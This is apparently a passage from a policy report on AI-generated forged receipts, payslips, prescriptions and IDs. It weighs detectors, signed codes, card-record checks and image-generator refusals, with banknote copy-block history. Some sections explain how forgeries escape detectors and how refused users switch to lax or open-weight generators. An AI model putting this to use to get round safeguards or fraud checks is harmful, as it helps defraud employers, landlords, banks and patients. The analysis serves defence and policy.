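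A survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, suggests a far bigger problem. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34% of the British and American professionals surveyed admitted using AI to make a fake expense receipt. Among Americans the figure was 40%, which PYMNTS breaks down as 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a lost receipt.

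Emburse's survey is hard to reconcile with AppZen's figures. AppZen caught 745 people across 174 customers. One of those customers is among the ten largest US companies, and a third of its staff alone would be far more than 745 people. Either AppZen misses almost everything or the survey greatly overstates how common the habit is, and both companies profit when finance departments are worried.

### What people notice

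In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's models to make 935 receipts and mixed them with 300 genuine ones. Thirty people and five general-purpose AI models then judged the images. The people were best at seeing visual differences between the two sets, but the best AI models were better at deciding which receipts were fake.

Image generators draw numbers without calculating them, so the prices on the fake receipts often didn't add up to the subtotal, or the tax didn't match the stated rate. When checking receipts, the better AI models routinely did the arithmetic, which people seldom do. Any clerk with a spreadsheet could do the same, although this clue will probably fade as generators get better at reasoning before they draw.

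Later forgeries seem harder to spot. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study of more than 3,000 receipts and forms that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had altered. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, which is about chance. Verifiers may do better with non-Latin scripts. When Das and colleagues had AI models fill in fields on identity cards, the models wrote 98% of the English fields correctly but only 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali.

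Experience may not help much either. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people who had worked in lending and gave each of them one applicant's bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI coding agents had made 134 forged documents by swapping the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine ones, and nobody told the reviewers about the forgeries.

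The reviewers returned 132 judgements, and only 14 (10.6%) gave a reason related to the forgery. All 14 concerned numbers that disagreed, such as an account number that changed between two parts of a statement. In seven of them the reviewer also complained about the statement's appearance, but the genuine original looked the same. Reviewers noticed the contradiction in 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves and in 5 of the 78 that only contradicted another file. They gave no valid reason for suspecting any of the 31 files without a contradiction.

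The study can't show how well the profession performs, because it used only three reviewers, paid them $25 or $30, and included no genuine files for comparison. The researchers' firm, Scam.ai, also sells detection. But the pattern makes sense. To catch a well-made PDF, a reviewer should compare the numbers across the whole application, because the page may look perfect.

### Software that looks for signs of AI

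Detection software looks for statistical traces that a generator or editing tool leaves in the pixels. It tends to work well on the kinds of forgery it was trained on and much less well on others.

Even the best public AI model tested by Das and colleagues had to reject 73% of genuine identity cards to limit the fakes it accepted to 1%. Detectors do much better with familiar designs. In another experiment they describe, cards from just 50 people in a new country were enough to bring a detector's error rate down to about 3%, at least for printed and on-screen copies. This approach is harder to apply to receipts, because every café has its own, whereas a country has only a handful of identity card designs.

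Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a test more relevant to receipts in *Beyond Natural Images*. They collected 545 photos of books, receipts, tickets and other papers, had AI models regenerate them, and ran six detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images. The best caught 59% of the AI-made documents, compared with 73% of AI-made versions of ordinary photos. The worst caught 5%, no better than chance. When one generator had changed the pictures only slightly, the best detector's rate fell to 23%.

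Forged documents are hard to detect partly because a document is mostly blank paper, which holds few traces of forgery. The evidence is concentrated around dense text, but many detectors examine only the centre of the image. Fu and colleagues improved their results by training a detector on the areas with the most text.

Small alterations are even harder to detect. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested detectors on receipts and forms in which AI had changed a number. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine page, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector fell from 0.96 on its usual material to 0.751, and another from 0.98 to 0.563. Retraining recovers some of the loss. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy for a new detector on pictures from GPT-Image-2, but an average of 78.7 out of 100 on tests of altered documents.

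Against this record, AI or Not's report that its own detector flagged every fake in its June audit needs careful reading. The audit produced 69 fakes, and a detector that missed 4% of fakes would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 69. The company also tested files straight from the generator, whereas a forger may send a photo of a printout. A bigger problem is that the company gave no false-alarm rate, because a program that called every picture fake would also score 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok 4 caught nearly all the AI-made receipts but also flagged 90.3% of the genuine ones.

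### Asking someone who already knows

Most payments leave a second record that someone forging a receipt can't edit. An employer can compare the date, time, merchant and total on a receipt with the company card's transactions, as TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* recommends. The tissue maker Sofidel, which has 7,000 employees in 17 countries, went further and stopped reimbursing staff. It gave them prepaid cards from Soldo, so each purchase is recorded in the accounts before anyone photographs a receipt. Soldo's marketing chief features in the article, but any company card would have the same effect.

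With the applicant's consent, many lenders can get transactions straight from the bank instead of relying on bank statements, and a US mortgage lender can get tax return data from the tax authority. A landlord can ring the employer named on a payslip, using a number they have looked up themselves and not the one printed on it. A pharmacist can ring the doctor to check a paper prescription, and where doctors send prescriptions to the pharmacy electronically, there is no paper to forge.

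These checks fail when nobody else holds a record. A bank, for example, has no record of what a customer bought with cash. Refund claims are harder still for retailers, because no outside record shows whether an item arrived damaged. In TechRadar's *AI image tools* (2026), Jason Grunberg of the fraud-prevention company Forter describes a $1.5 million scheme over Christmas 2025 that used AI-altered photos of damage. Forter recommends judging the customer's account instead, including its age, its devices and its earlier claims. Forter sells that service, and it would do little against a first-time cheat, though a shop can also ask for the damaged item back.

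### Bills and tills that sign

Issuers could remove the problem by signing ordinary papers, as India does with its identity card. France has a standard for this called 2D-Doc, a square barcode that holds a document's main details and the issuer's signature. French tax notices carry it, and so do some utility bills, which people use to prove their address. The standard also covers payslips. A verifier with the right reader can check the code much as UIDAI's reader checks an Aadhaar card.

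Private companies don't have to use 2D-Doc codes, which limits their value. A landlord can't reject a payslip for lacking a code if most honest applicants' payslips lack one too, so a forger can imitate an employer that doesn't use them.

Austria and Germany made signing compulsory for electronic tills because their tax offices wanted to stop restaurants and shops from deleting sales. Since April 2017, Austrian tills above a modest turnover have had to sign each receipt. Each signature includes a value calculated from the previous one, so a missing sale breaks the chain. Germany brought in certified security devices for electronic tills from 2020. The signature data appear on the receipt, often in a QR code.

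An employer could use these codes to check a claim, but the designers had tax inspectors in mind. The signed data include the time and the totals but not the dishes, so a forger could change three bottles of wine to a set lunch without invalidating the signature. The German code can include the public key needed to check it, so a forger could attach a key of their own, as with Aadhaar files. The employer would need to know that the key belongs to a real till in that restaurant, but German businesses report their tills to the tax office, not to a public directory. Germany also let businesses continue without an electronic till, so a handwritten bill may be genuine.

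An employee could also claim for a meal they didn't buy by picking up a stranger's receipt from the next table, and its signature would be valid. An employer can at least spot two people claiming the same receipt number.

Researchers are working on invisible marks. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes one that an issuer adds to a genuine page so that software can later find any altered area. On 100 altered pages, the method scored 0.955 out of 1 for locating the changes. After mild JPEG compression, which photos commonly undergo when people send them, the score dropped to 0.319. A signed code survives compression much better because the scanner only has to make out the squares.

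### One dinner, checked three ways

Suppose an employee uses a receipt made with an AI image generator to claim $73.61 for a client dinner that never took place. The receipt lists four items at $28.50, $24.00, $9.50 and $6.00, which add up to $68.00. Tax at 8.25% adds $5.61.

A manager sees the name of a real restaurant, creased paper and a sensible amount on the receipt, and approves it. Adding up the items would expose the fake if the generator had printed an incorrect subtotal of $66.00, but nothing on the page would reveal a fake with correct sums.

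The company then tries a detector that performs like the best one in Fu and colleagues' test. It has a 59% chance of flagging this receipt. The rarer fakes are, the less useful a flag is. If the company receives 10,000 receipts a month and 50 are fake, the detector flags about 30 of the fakes and 498 genuine receipts, so only about one flagged receipt in 18 is fake. If each flag takes five minutes to check, staff would spend 44 hours a month on them and still miss 20 fakes. Accusing anyone based on a flag alone would be a serious mistake.

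Checking the company card records takes seconds and can be automated. The records show no payment to that restaurant on that day, so the employee has to explain. They may say they paid in cash, and the company then has to decide whether it accepts such claims at all.

| False claim | Reading the receipt | Detector | Company card record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dinner, AI-made receipt | Works if the sums or details are wrong | Catches some, with many false alarms | No matching payment |
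| Real dinner, total raised | Works if the sums are wrong | Weak on small alterations | The amounts differ |
| Invented dinner, supposedly paid in cash | Works if the sums or details are wrong | Catches some, with many false alarms | Nothing to compare |
| Real dinner with family, claimed as a client dinner | No help | No help | Payment matches, so no help |

The card check also produces false alarms. A customer may add a tip after the restaurant prints the receipt, so the software needs to allow for honest claims where the receipt and the card charge differ. The kind of fraud in the last row predates AI, and only a manager who asks who the client was is likely to catch it.

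### Is a receipt too ordinary to refuse?

Refusals by image generators can help more here than against forged passports. There are many verifiers, and most have no detector, chip reader or access to bank records. The forgers are mostly amateurs using tools that can be set to refuse. In Emburse's survey, 36% of those who admitted making a fake receipt had used AI that their employer paid for, which will usually mean a hosted model. TechFinitive quotes a median of $32 for an AI-made fake, and someone padding an expense claim by that amount is unlikely to install an open-weight model to do it.

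If 90 of every 100 receipt forgers use hosted models, refusals block 90% of them, and half of those blocked go elsewhere, refusals prevent about 40 forgeries. The earlier hypothetical, in which only 40 forgers used hosted models, gave 18. More than half of blocked forgers may go elsewhere, because receipt templates were the usual tool until 2025 and are still for sale. Refusals by image generators also do not prevent forgeries like those in Ren and colleagues' study, where coding agents rewrote the text of real PDFs without generating an image.

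A blanket refusal to generate receipts would also burden honest users more than one covering passports, because pictures of receipts have many more ordinary uses. Restaurants design their own, teachers set exercises with them, software companies need thousands to test their products, and Zhang and colleagues made 935 for research. As with passports, whether the refusal would be worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are fraudulent, which only the providers can estimate.

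A narrower rule against changing the total on a photo of a real receipt would do less damage, because there are few honest reasons to make that change. A provider that sees both the photo and the instruction can recognise such a request. It could also print "sample" across invented receipts, as ChatGPT did with some identity cards. Provenance marks are more useful on receipts than on identity cards, because employees often upload the file itself and honest employees seldom need AI to produce a receipt. Expense software could check every claim for a mark, though a mark alone wouldn't prove fraud, since some employees only recreate a receipt they lost.

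Prescriptions for controlled drugs deserve a stricter rule than receipts. Far fewer people have an honest need for a realistic fake prescription, and a pharmacist who accepts one may supply a dangerous drug, while an employer who accepts a fake receipt usually loses a small sum.

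## What each defence costs, what it covers and who should carry the duty

An image generator that refuses to draw prescriptions does not stop someone from using a stolen genuine one. Every defence leaves a gap like this, and each puts its costs on different people.

| Defence | Frauds it can stop | Who pays for it | What it costs honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a hosted generator | Invented and altered documents | The provider | Refused film props, teaching materials and test data | The forger uses an open-weight model, a template or Photoshop |
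| Provenance mark | Invented and altered documents | The provider, and any verifier that reads the mark | Questions about a genuine photo they tidied up with AI | A new photo of the image loses the mark, or the tool never added one |
| Signed code | Invented and altered documents, and another person's document if the verifier compares faces | The issuer, and the verifier in staff time | Replacing an old document that has no code | The verifier looks at the card instead of scanning it |
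| Passport chip or identity wallet | All three frauds, if the verifier also checks the person | The issuer and the verifier | Exclusion of people without a chip or a suitable phone | The verifier accepts a photo from anyone who claims to have neither |
| Selfie and liveness check | Another person's genuine document | The verifier | Wrongful rejections, especially in poor light | The forger's own face is on the card, or the forger injects a video |
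| Detection software | Invented and altered documents | The verifier | Suspicion of genuine papers | New generators and small edits escape it |
| Someone else's record, such as a card payment or an issuer's register | Invented and altered documents, and another person's document if the record holds a portrait | The verifier, and whoever keeps the record | Less privacy, and delays when records disagree | No record exists, or the forger copied genuine details |

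AI or Not's audit, UIDAI's handbook and the DHS trials document ways these defences fail, but there is much less evidence that any of them reduces fraud. Nobody has published a count of the forgers who gave up after meeting one of these defences, so any estimate of how much fraud they prevent depends on assumptions.

### How many forgeries do refusals prevent?

Suppose that half of all forgers start with a hosted chatbot, the chatbot refuses 90% of them, and 80% of those refused switch to another tool and complete the forgery. Of 100 forgers, 50 start with the chatbot and 45 are refused, of whom 36 switch tools and 9 give up. Refusals therefore prevent 9% of forgeries.

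All three inputs are guesses. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Forgeries prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Refusals stop 99% of requests, not 90% | 9.9% |
| 90% of forgers start with a hosted chatbot, not 50% | 16.2% |
| 50% of stopped forgers switch tools, not 80% | 22.5% |
| 90% of stopped forgers switch tools, not 80% | 4.5% |

The share who switch matters most. From the starting assumptions, cutting it by one percentage point prevents another 0.45 forgeries per 100, while raising the refusal rate by one point prevents 0.1. Of the three numbers, a provider directly controls only the refusal rate, and even a perfect filter would prevent just 10% of forgeries.

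This probably understates the benefit, because it treats the forger's second tool as equal to the first. Suppose a verifier rejects 30% of pictures from the hosted chatbot and 50% of those from other tools. Refusals then cut the number of successful forgeries from 60 of the 100 to 46 or 47, a fall of more than a fifth, because nine people give up and 36 others send worse pictures. This extra gain depends on the verifier's scrutiny falling in the narrow range where a better picture makes a difference.

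### Forgers switch verifiers too

Displacement can also weaken checks by verifiers. Suppose half of verifiers scan signed codes, scanning catches 90% of the fakes they receive, and 80% of the forgers they turn away take the same fake to a verifier who doesn't scan. Scanning then prevents 9% of forgeries, the same share as refusals did.

Scanning prevents more forgeries as more verifiers adopt it, because each new verifier that scans makes it harder for forgers to find one that doesn't. If rejected forgers can't tell who scans, and those who try again pick their next verifier at random, scanning prevents about 14% of forgeries when half of verifiers do it, 46% when nine in ten do, and 64% when all of them do. A regulator can require every bank to read signed data, but it has no practical way to stop a model on a forger's own computer from producing forgeries.

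A verifier that scans documents also protects itself, even if forgers go elsewhere. If a bank catches 90% of fakes and every forger then moves to another bank, the first bank has still avoided most of its losses. A provider that refuses a request protects other people, but only if the forger doesn't switch tools. The drawback of scanning is that it pushes forgers towards the least careful verifiers, who are often landlords and small shops with the least to spend on checks.

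### Put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, judges Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* to be the most important book on the theory of accident law and other civil wrongs in fifty years. The book's best-known idea, as a Federalist Society explainer summarises it, is that in some situations whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it.

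Applied to forgery, the argument has three premises: society wants to keep the combined cost of fraud and fraud prevention as low as possible, someone can usually prevent a given forgery more cheaply than anyone else, and people who must pay for a loss will prevent it whenever prevention costs less. If they hold, the law should put the loss on whoever can prevent the forgery most cheaply. For a fake restaurant receipt, that is normally the employer, who already has the company card records.

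Refusing image requests could cost less per forgery prevented than checking documents, even though refusals prevent few forgeries. In the earlier hypothetical, a filter refused 198,000 honest requests to stop 38,000 fraudulent ones. If 80% of the stopped forgers switch tools, that is about 26 honest refusals for each forgery prevented. If each refusal wastes a dollar of the user's time, each prevented forgery costs $26, ignoring the cost of running the filter. A bank that spends $2 checking each applicant, where one in 100 is a forger and the check catches 90% of forgers, spends $222 for each forgery it catches. Most frauds on a bank cost more than that, so it can be worth paying for both defences.

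The main objection to the cheapest-preventer rule comes from the economist Hal Varian, who notes in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) that the rule is correct only in special circumstances, such as when one party's effort can replace another's. Document checks often need two parties. For example, the issuer must print a code and the bank must scan it. If the law puts the whole loss on the bank, the issuer has no financial reason to sign its documents. India has the opposite problem, since UIDAI signs every new card but verifiers who don't scan them rarely face consequences.

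### A defence is only as strong as its weakest supplier

Varian distinguishes three ways people's efforts can combine, using the example of a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the city's safety depends on everyone's effort. If attackers come over the lowest point, it depends on the least effort any builder made. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the greatest effort.

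The case against relying on refusals is that a forger needs only one generator that will comply, and can try several in an afternoon. Suppose three providers refuse 90%, 90% and 20% of requests for forgeries. The average is 67%, but a forger who knows which provider is lax faces a refusal rate of 20%. If the two strict providers improve to 99%, that forger's chances don't change. If the forger can use an open-weight model with no filter, the rate falls to zero.

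In Varian's analysis of incentives, when security depends only on the least careful participant, nobody gains by being more careful than that participant, so the others have reason to lower their effort to match. If participants' costs differ, the system also becomes less reliable as their number grows, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone who finds care expensive. On this account, refusals should weaken as more companies release image models.

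But the argument assumes that forgers find the most permissive generator, and someone padding a lunch claim may not look for it. The wall comparison fits better the more stopped forgers switch tools. If all of them switch, only the laxest generator matters, and if none do, each provider's refusals count separately. Providers' behaviour doesn't quite fit either. Google tightened Gemini after the Aadhaar episode although forgers could already download open models, presumably because embarrassing headlines harmed it in a way that Varian's model leaves out.

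### The model can't know how someone will use the picture

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection to refusals. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it. The model has no reliable information about that use, and a person with bad intentions can leave out anything that would reveal them. The model must therefore either help both honest and dishonest users or refuse both. Their example is a phishing email, which differs from an ordinary email only in the page it links to. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners for phishing. By the same reasoning, the defence against a false passport belongs mainly in the bank's identity check.

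Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. In a footnote they also accept that, although a model can't verify that the person shown has consented, a blanket refusal to produce nudes can be worthwhile because developers can accept losing the honest uses. The question for documents is then how much honest use a refusal would block. Refusing every email would be absurd, refusing every receipt would block a lot, and refusing realistic passports might be tolerable.

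*AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes the same point more generally. It accepts that many safeguards belong in the system around a model or where people use it, but rejects blanket statements that rule out either these safeguards or those in the model itself. This is persuasive for altered documents, because someone who uploads a photo of a licence and asks for a different year of birth has supplied much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

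They also concede that the provider of a hosted model can look back over an account's history, which may include hundreds of requests, and that this is much easier than judging one request at a time. A customer who asks for forty licences in forty names is unlikely to need them for a film. This is a stronger argument for account monitoring than for stricter filters.

### Refusals buy time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates measures that limit what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm once people have the capability. Refusals are in the first group. Adaptation can make misuse harder or riskier, stop it from succeeding, or repair the damage. For document fraud, examples are, in that order, prosecuting the owner of OnlyFake, scanning a signed code and warning a victim at a confirmed address.

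Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on AI to become less practical as development gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Limits also block useful work, not just misuse. For both reasons, Bernardi and colleagues want society to invest more in adaptation alongside limits.

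The case for refusals as a stopgap is that adaptation is slow, as the EU's wallets show, and forgers won't wait for it. Refusals prevent some fraud in the meantime, so providers should keep refusing while the checks remain weak, even though the benefit will shrink.

Verifiers may waste the time that image generators' refusals give them. Keeping forgeries out of sight also removes the kind of embarrassment that prompted OKX to tighten its checks. There may not be much time left anyway, because open-weight models are only modestly behind hosted ones. The argument for refusals is strongest where verifiers have a deadline. Banks in the EU have until July 2027 to prepare for the new identity rules, and refusals could reduce their losses until then. The argument is weaker for landlords, who have no such deadline.

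### Photocopiers that refuse banknotes

Central banks have already tried putting a defence in copying equipment. Digital equipment had made counterfeiting possible for amateurs. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that the share of counterfeiting operations using digital methods, among those US authorities broke up, rose from under 20% in 1995 to 93% in 2001. The governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a countermeasure in May 2000, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 members.

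The group's Counterfeit Deterrence System puts a digital watermark into a note's artwork. Currency News explains that when someone tries to copy a protected note, participating equipment recognises the mark, stops the job and alerts the user. The group gave its code to the industry for free, and Adobe included it in Photoshop CS in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Other image software and many colour copiers also used it. Confidentiality agreements kept the list of companies secret, and the group had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature.

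Several conditions made this feasible. A small number of companies made most of the copiers, printers and professional image software. The central banks designed the banknotes themselves, so they could add a mark that machines would recognise. Few honest people need an exact copy of a banknote, although some graphic designers complained that the code would block lawful pictures of money. The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* also say that the system doesn't noticeably slow equipment or track its users.

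The most important condition was that anyone can check a banknote by hand. The block only had to deter people making poor copies, because a cashier could catch most of the rest by touch. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 detected fakes per million genuine notes, most of them easy to spot.

It is unclear how much of that success is due to the block. The National Research Council committee had no doubt that it deterred casual counterfeiters, but called such technology "not a panacea" because a determined hacker could get round it. Even in 2005, ink-jet fakes made up $29.2 million of the $56.2 million in counterfeits passed in the United States. In *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, Judson (2025) found that the annual value of fakes passed there grew about two and a half times between 2000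 and 2023, while the supply of genuine dollars more than quadrupled.

Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, attributes the lower rate partly to more secure notes and public education. Redesigned notes began to appear in October 2003, the same month as the new Photoshop, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Nearly 90% of the fakes in denominations of $20 and below are still crude, typically made on ink-jet printers or copiers. The block was meant to stop fakes made on those machines, though there might have been many more without it.

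### Where the block didn't reach

Organised counterfeiters used other equipment. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* describes a British gang that printed fake £20 notes on commercial offset presses. A court jailed its members for conspiring to supply more than £12 million in fake notes, of which £1.8 million entered circulation. Similarly, OnlyFake's bulk customers never needed ChatGPT to get forged documents.

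Free software was another gap in banknote detection. In June 2004, metamatic, a user of the technology forum Slashdot, reported an EU plan to make detection code compulsory in graphics software and asked how that could apply to open-source programs (*Mandatory Banknote Detection Code?*). Anyone can edit and rebuild such programs to remove the check. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty.

Labels have also been disappointing. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports that the simple fakes found in Germany in the first half of 2026 included notes marked "movie money" or "prop copy" that people had accepted as payment. ChatGPT prints "sample" on some documents, but that label also works only if someone reads it.

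The banknote block supports the argument for buying time, since better notes and better-trained cashiers arrived while it was deterring amateurs. It partly answers Varian's wall, because a few large suppliers covered much of the casual counterfeiting despite the gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has less force here, because few people have an honest reason to copy a whole note. It would have been hard to pick a single cheapest preventer under Calabresi's rule, since the central banks, the equipment makers and the cashiers each did something the others couldn't.

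A passport office could try something similar by adding a common watermark to its documents, so that hosted generators could recognise the document in an uploaded photo and refuse to edit it. The mark would have to survive being photographed by a phone, and it would not prevent someone from generating a passport from scratch. Receipts come from too many issuers for this to work. For passports, the watermark is worth trying because the hosted market is fairly concentrated. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe's creative studio* reports that Adobe's Firefly offers OpenAI's models, so one supplier's filter can cover several products if its developer interface is as strict as its app. AI or Not's audit suggests that the interface is sometimes less strict.

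### Is it better to block making or passing?

The National Research Council committee compared two imaginary banknote features. One deters 10% of attempts to make a fake and 90% of attempts to pass one, and the other has those percentages swapped. In the committee's model, three times as much counterfeit money circulated with the second feature, which mainly deters making fakes, as with the first, even though the percentages add up to the same total.

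This is because banknotes change hands repeatedly. Suppose counterfeiters attempt 100 fakes. With a feature that helps cashiers spot fakes, 90 are made and 10% of those get past the first cashier. With a feature that makes notes harder to copy, 10 are made and 90% get past. Nine fakes get through either way, but with the first feature cashiers catch most of the remaining fakes each time someone tries to spend them, while with the second they catch few.

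The committee offered these numbers as an illustration and warned against basing policy on the model. The numbers apply only partly to documents. An employee normally submits a false receipt once, and the two approaches work equally well for a single check. Someone who takes the same false passport to ten banks is more like a counterfeiter whose note keeps circulating, because each bank that checks properly is another chance to stop them. The model also leaves out displacement, which would weaken both features.

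### Who loses when a forgery succeeds?

Whoever is holding counterfeit cash when someone detects it bears the loss, and CBCDG confirms that nobody reimburses them. This gives cashiers and shops a reason to check, and they have the means, but the incentive is imperfect. Equipment makers told the National Research Council committee that some retailers avoided buying detectors for their counting machines because they would then have to deal with fakes their cashiers had already accepted.

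Document fraud often separates the loss from the power to prevent it.

| Forgery | Who usually loses | Can they improve the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented receipt | The employer | Yes, by using card records |
| False payslip | The landlord | Partly, by ringing the employer on a number they looked up |
| Bank account in a stranger's name | The stranger and any later victims, as well as the bank | Only the bank can |
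| Forged prescription for a dangerous drug | Whoever takes the drug | Only the pharmacist can, by ringing the doctor |

Employers already have strong reasons to fix their own checks, so a law forcing them to would add little. Banks have less reason to do so. In the earlier example, a bank would keep a weak check because the stricter one would cost it $20,000 more in lost business than it saved in fraud. If the law made the bank repay each of the 20 people impersonated more than $1,000, which is a third of what each person lost, the stricter check would pay for itself.

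Making generators pay is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the social cost of misuse, since they profit from the good uses, but admit that the law provides no way to make them do so. The victim would first have to show which generator made the picture. And if a provider had to repay every employer deceived by an AI-made receipt, employers would have less reason to check their card records. Varian describes this problem with strict liability, under which a party pays for a loss however careful it was. If the payments are too generous, people may even want to be injured.

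Varian recommends a negligence rule when several parties must each do their part. A court or regulator sets a standard of reasonable care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the resulting losses. Under this rule, a bank that accepted only a photo of a document when it could have read the chip would be liable, but one that read the chip and compared the face would not. A hosted provider would meet the standard if it refused obvious alterations of identity documents, applied the same rules in its app and its developer interface, and acted on accounts that repeatedly requested such alterations. India's requirement of "reasonable and appropriate" measures already resembles this standard, while the US statute on false identification punishes forgers but doesn't require generators to refuse anything.

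The standard would have to be lower for landlords. Few of them have chip readers, and most handle a few applications a year, so a rule written for banks would mainly encourage them to demand more papers from honest tenants. Issuers could help landlords most by printing signed codes, which any phone can check, on payslips and bills. Until issuers do this, a chatbot's refusal to forge a document protects a landlord more than it protects a bank, even if four out of five refused forgers find another tool.
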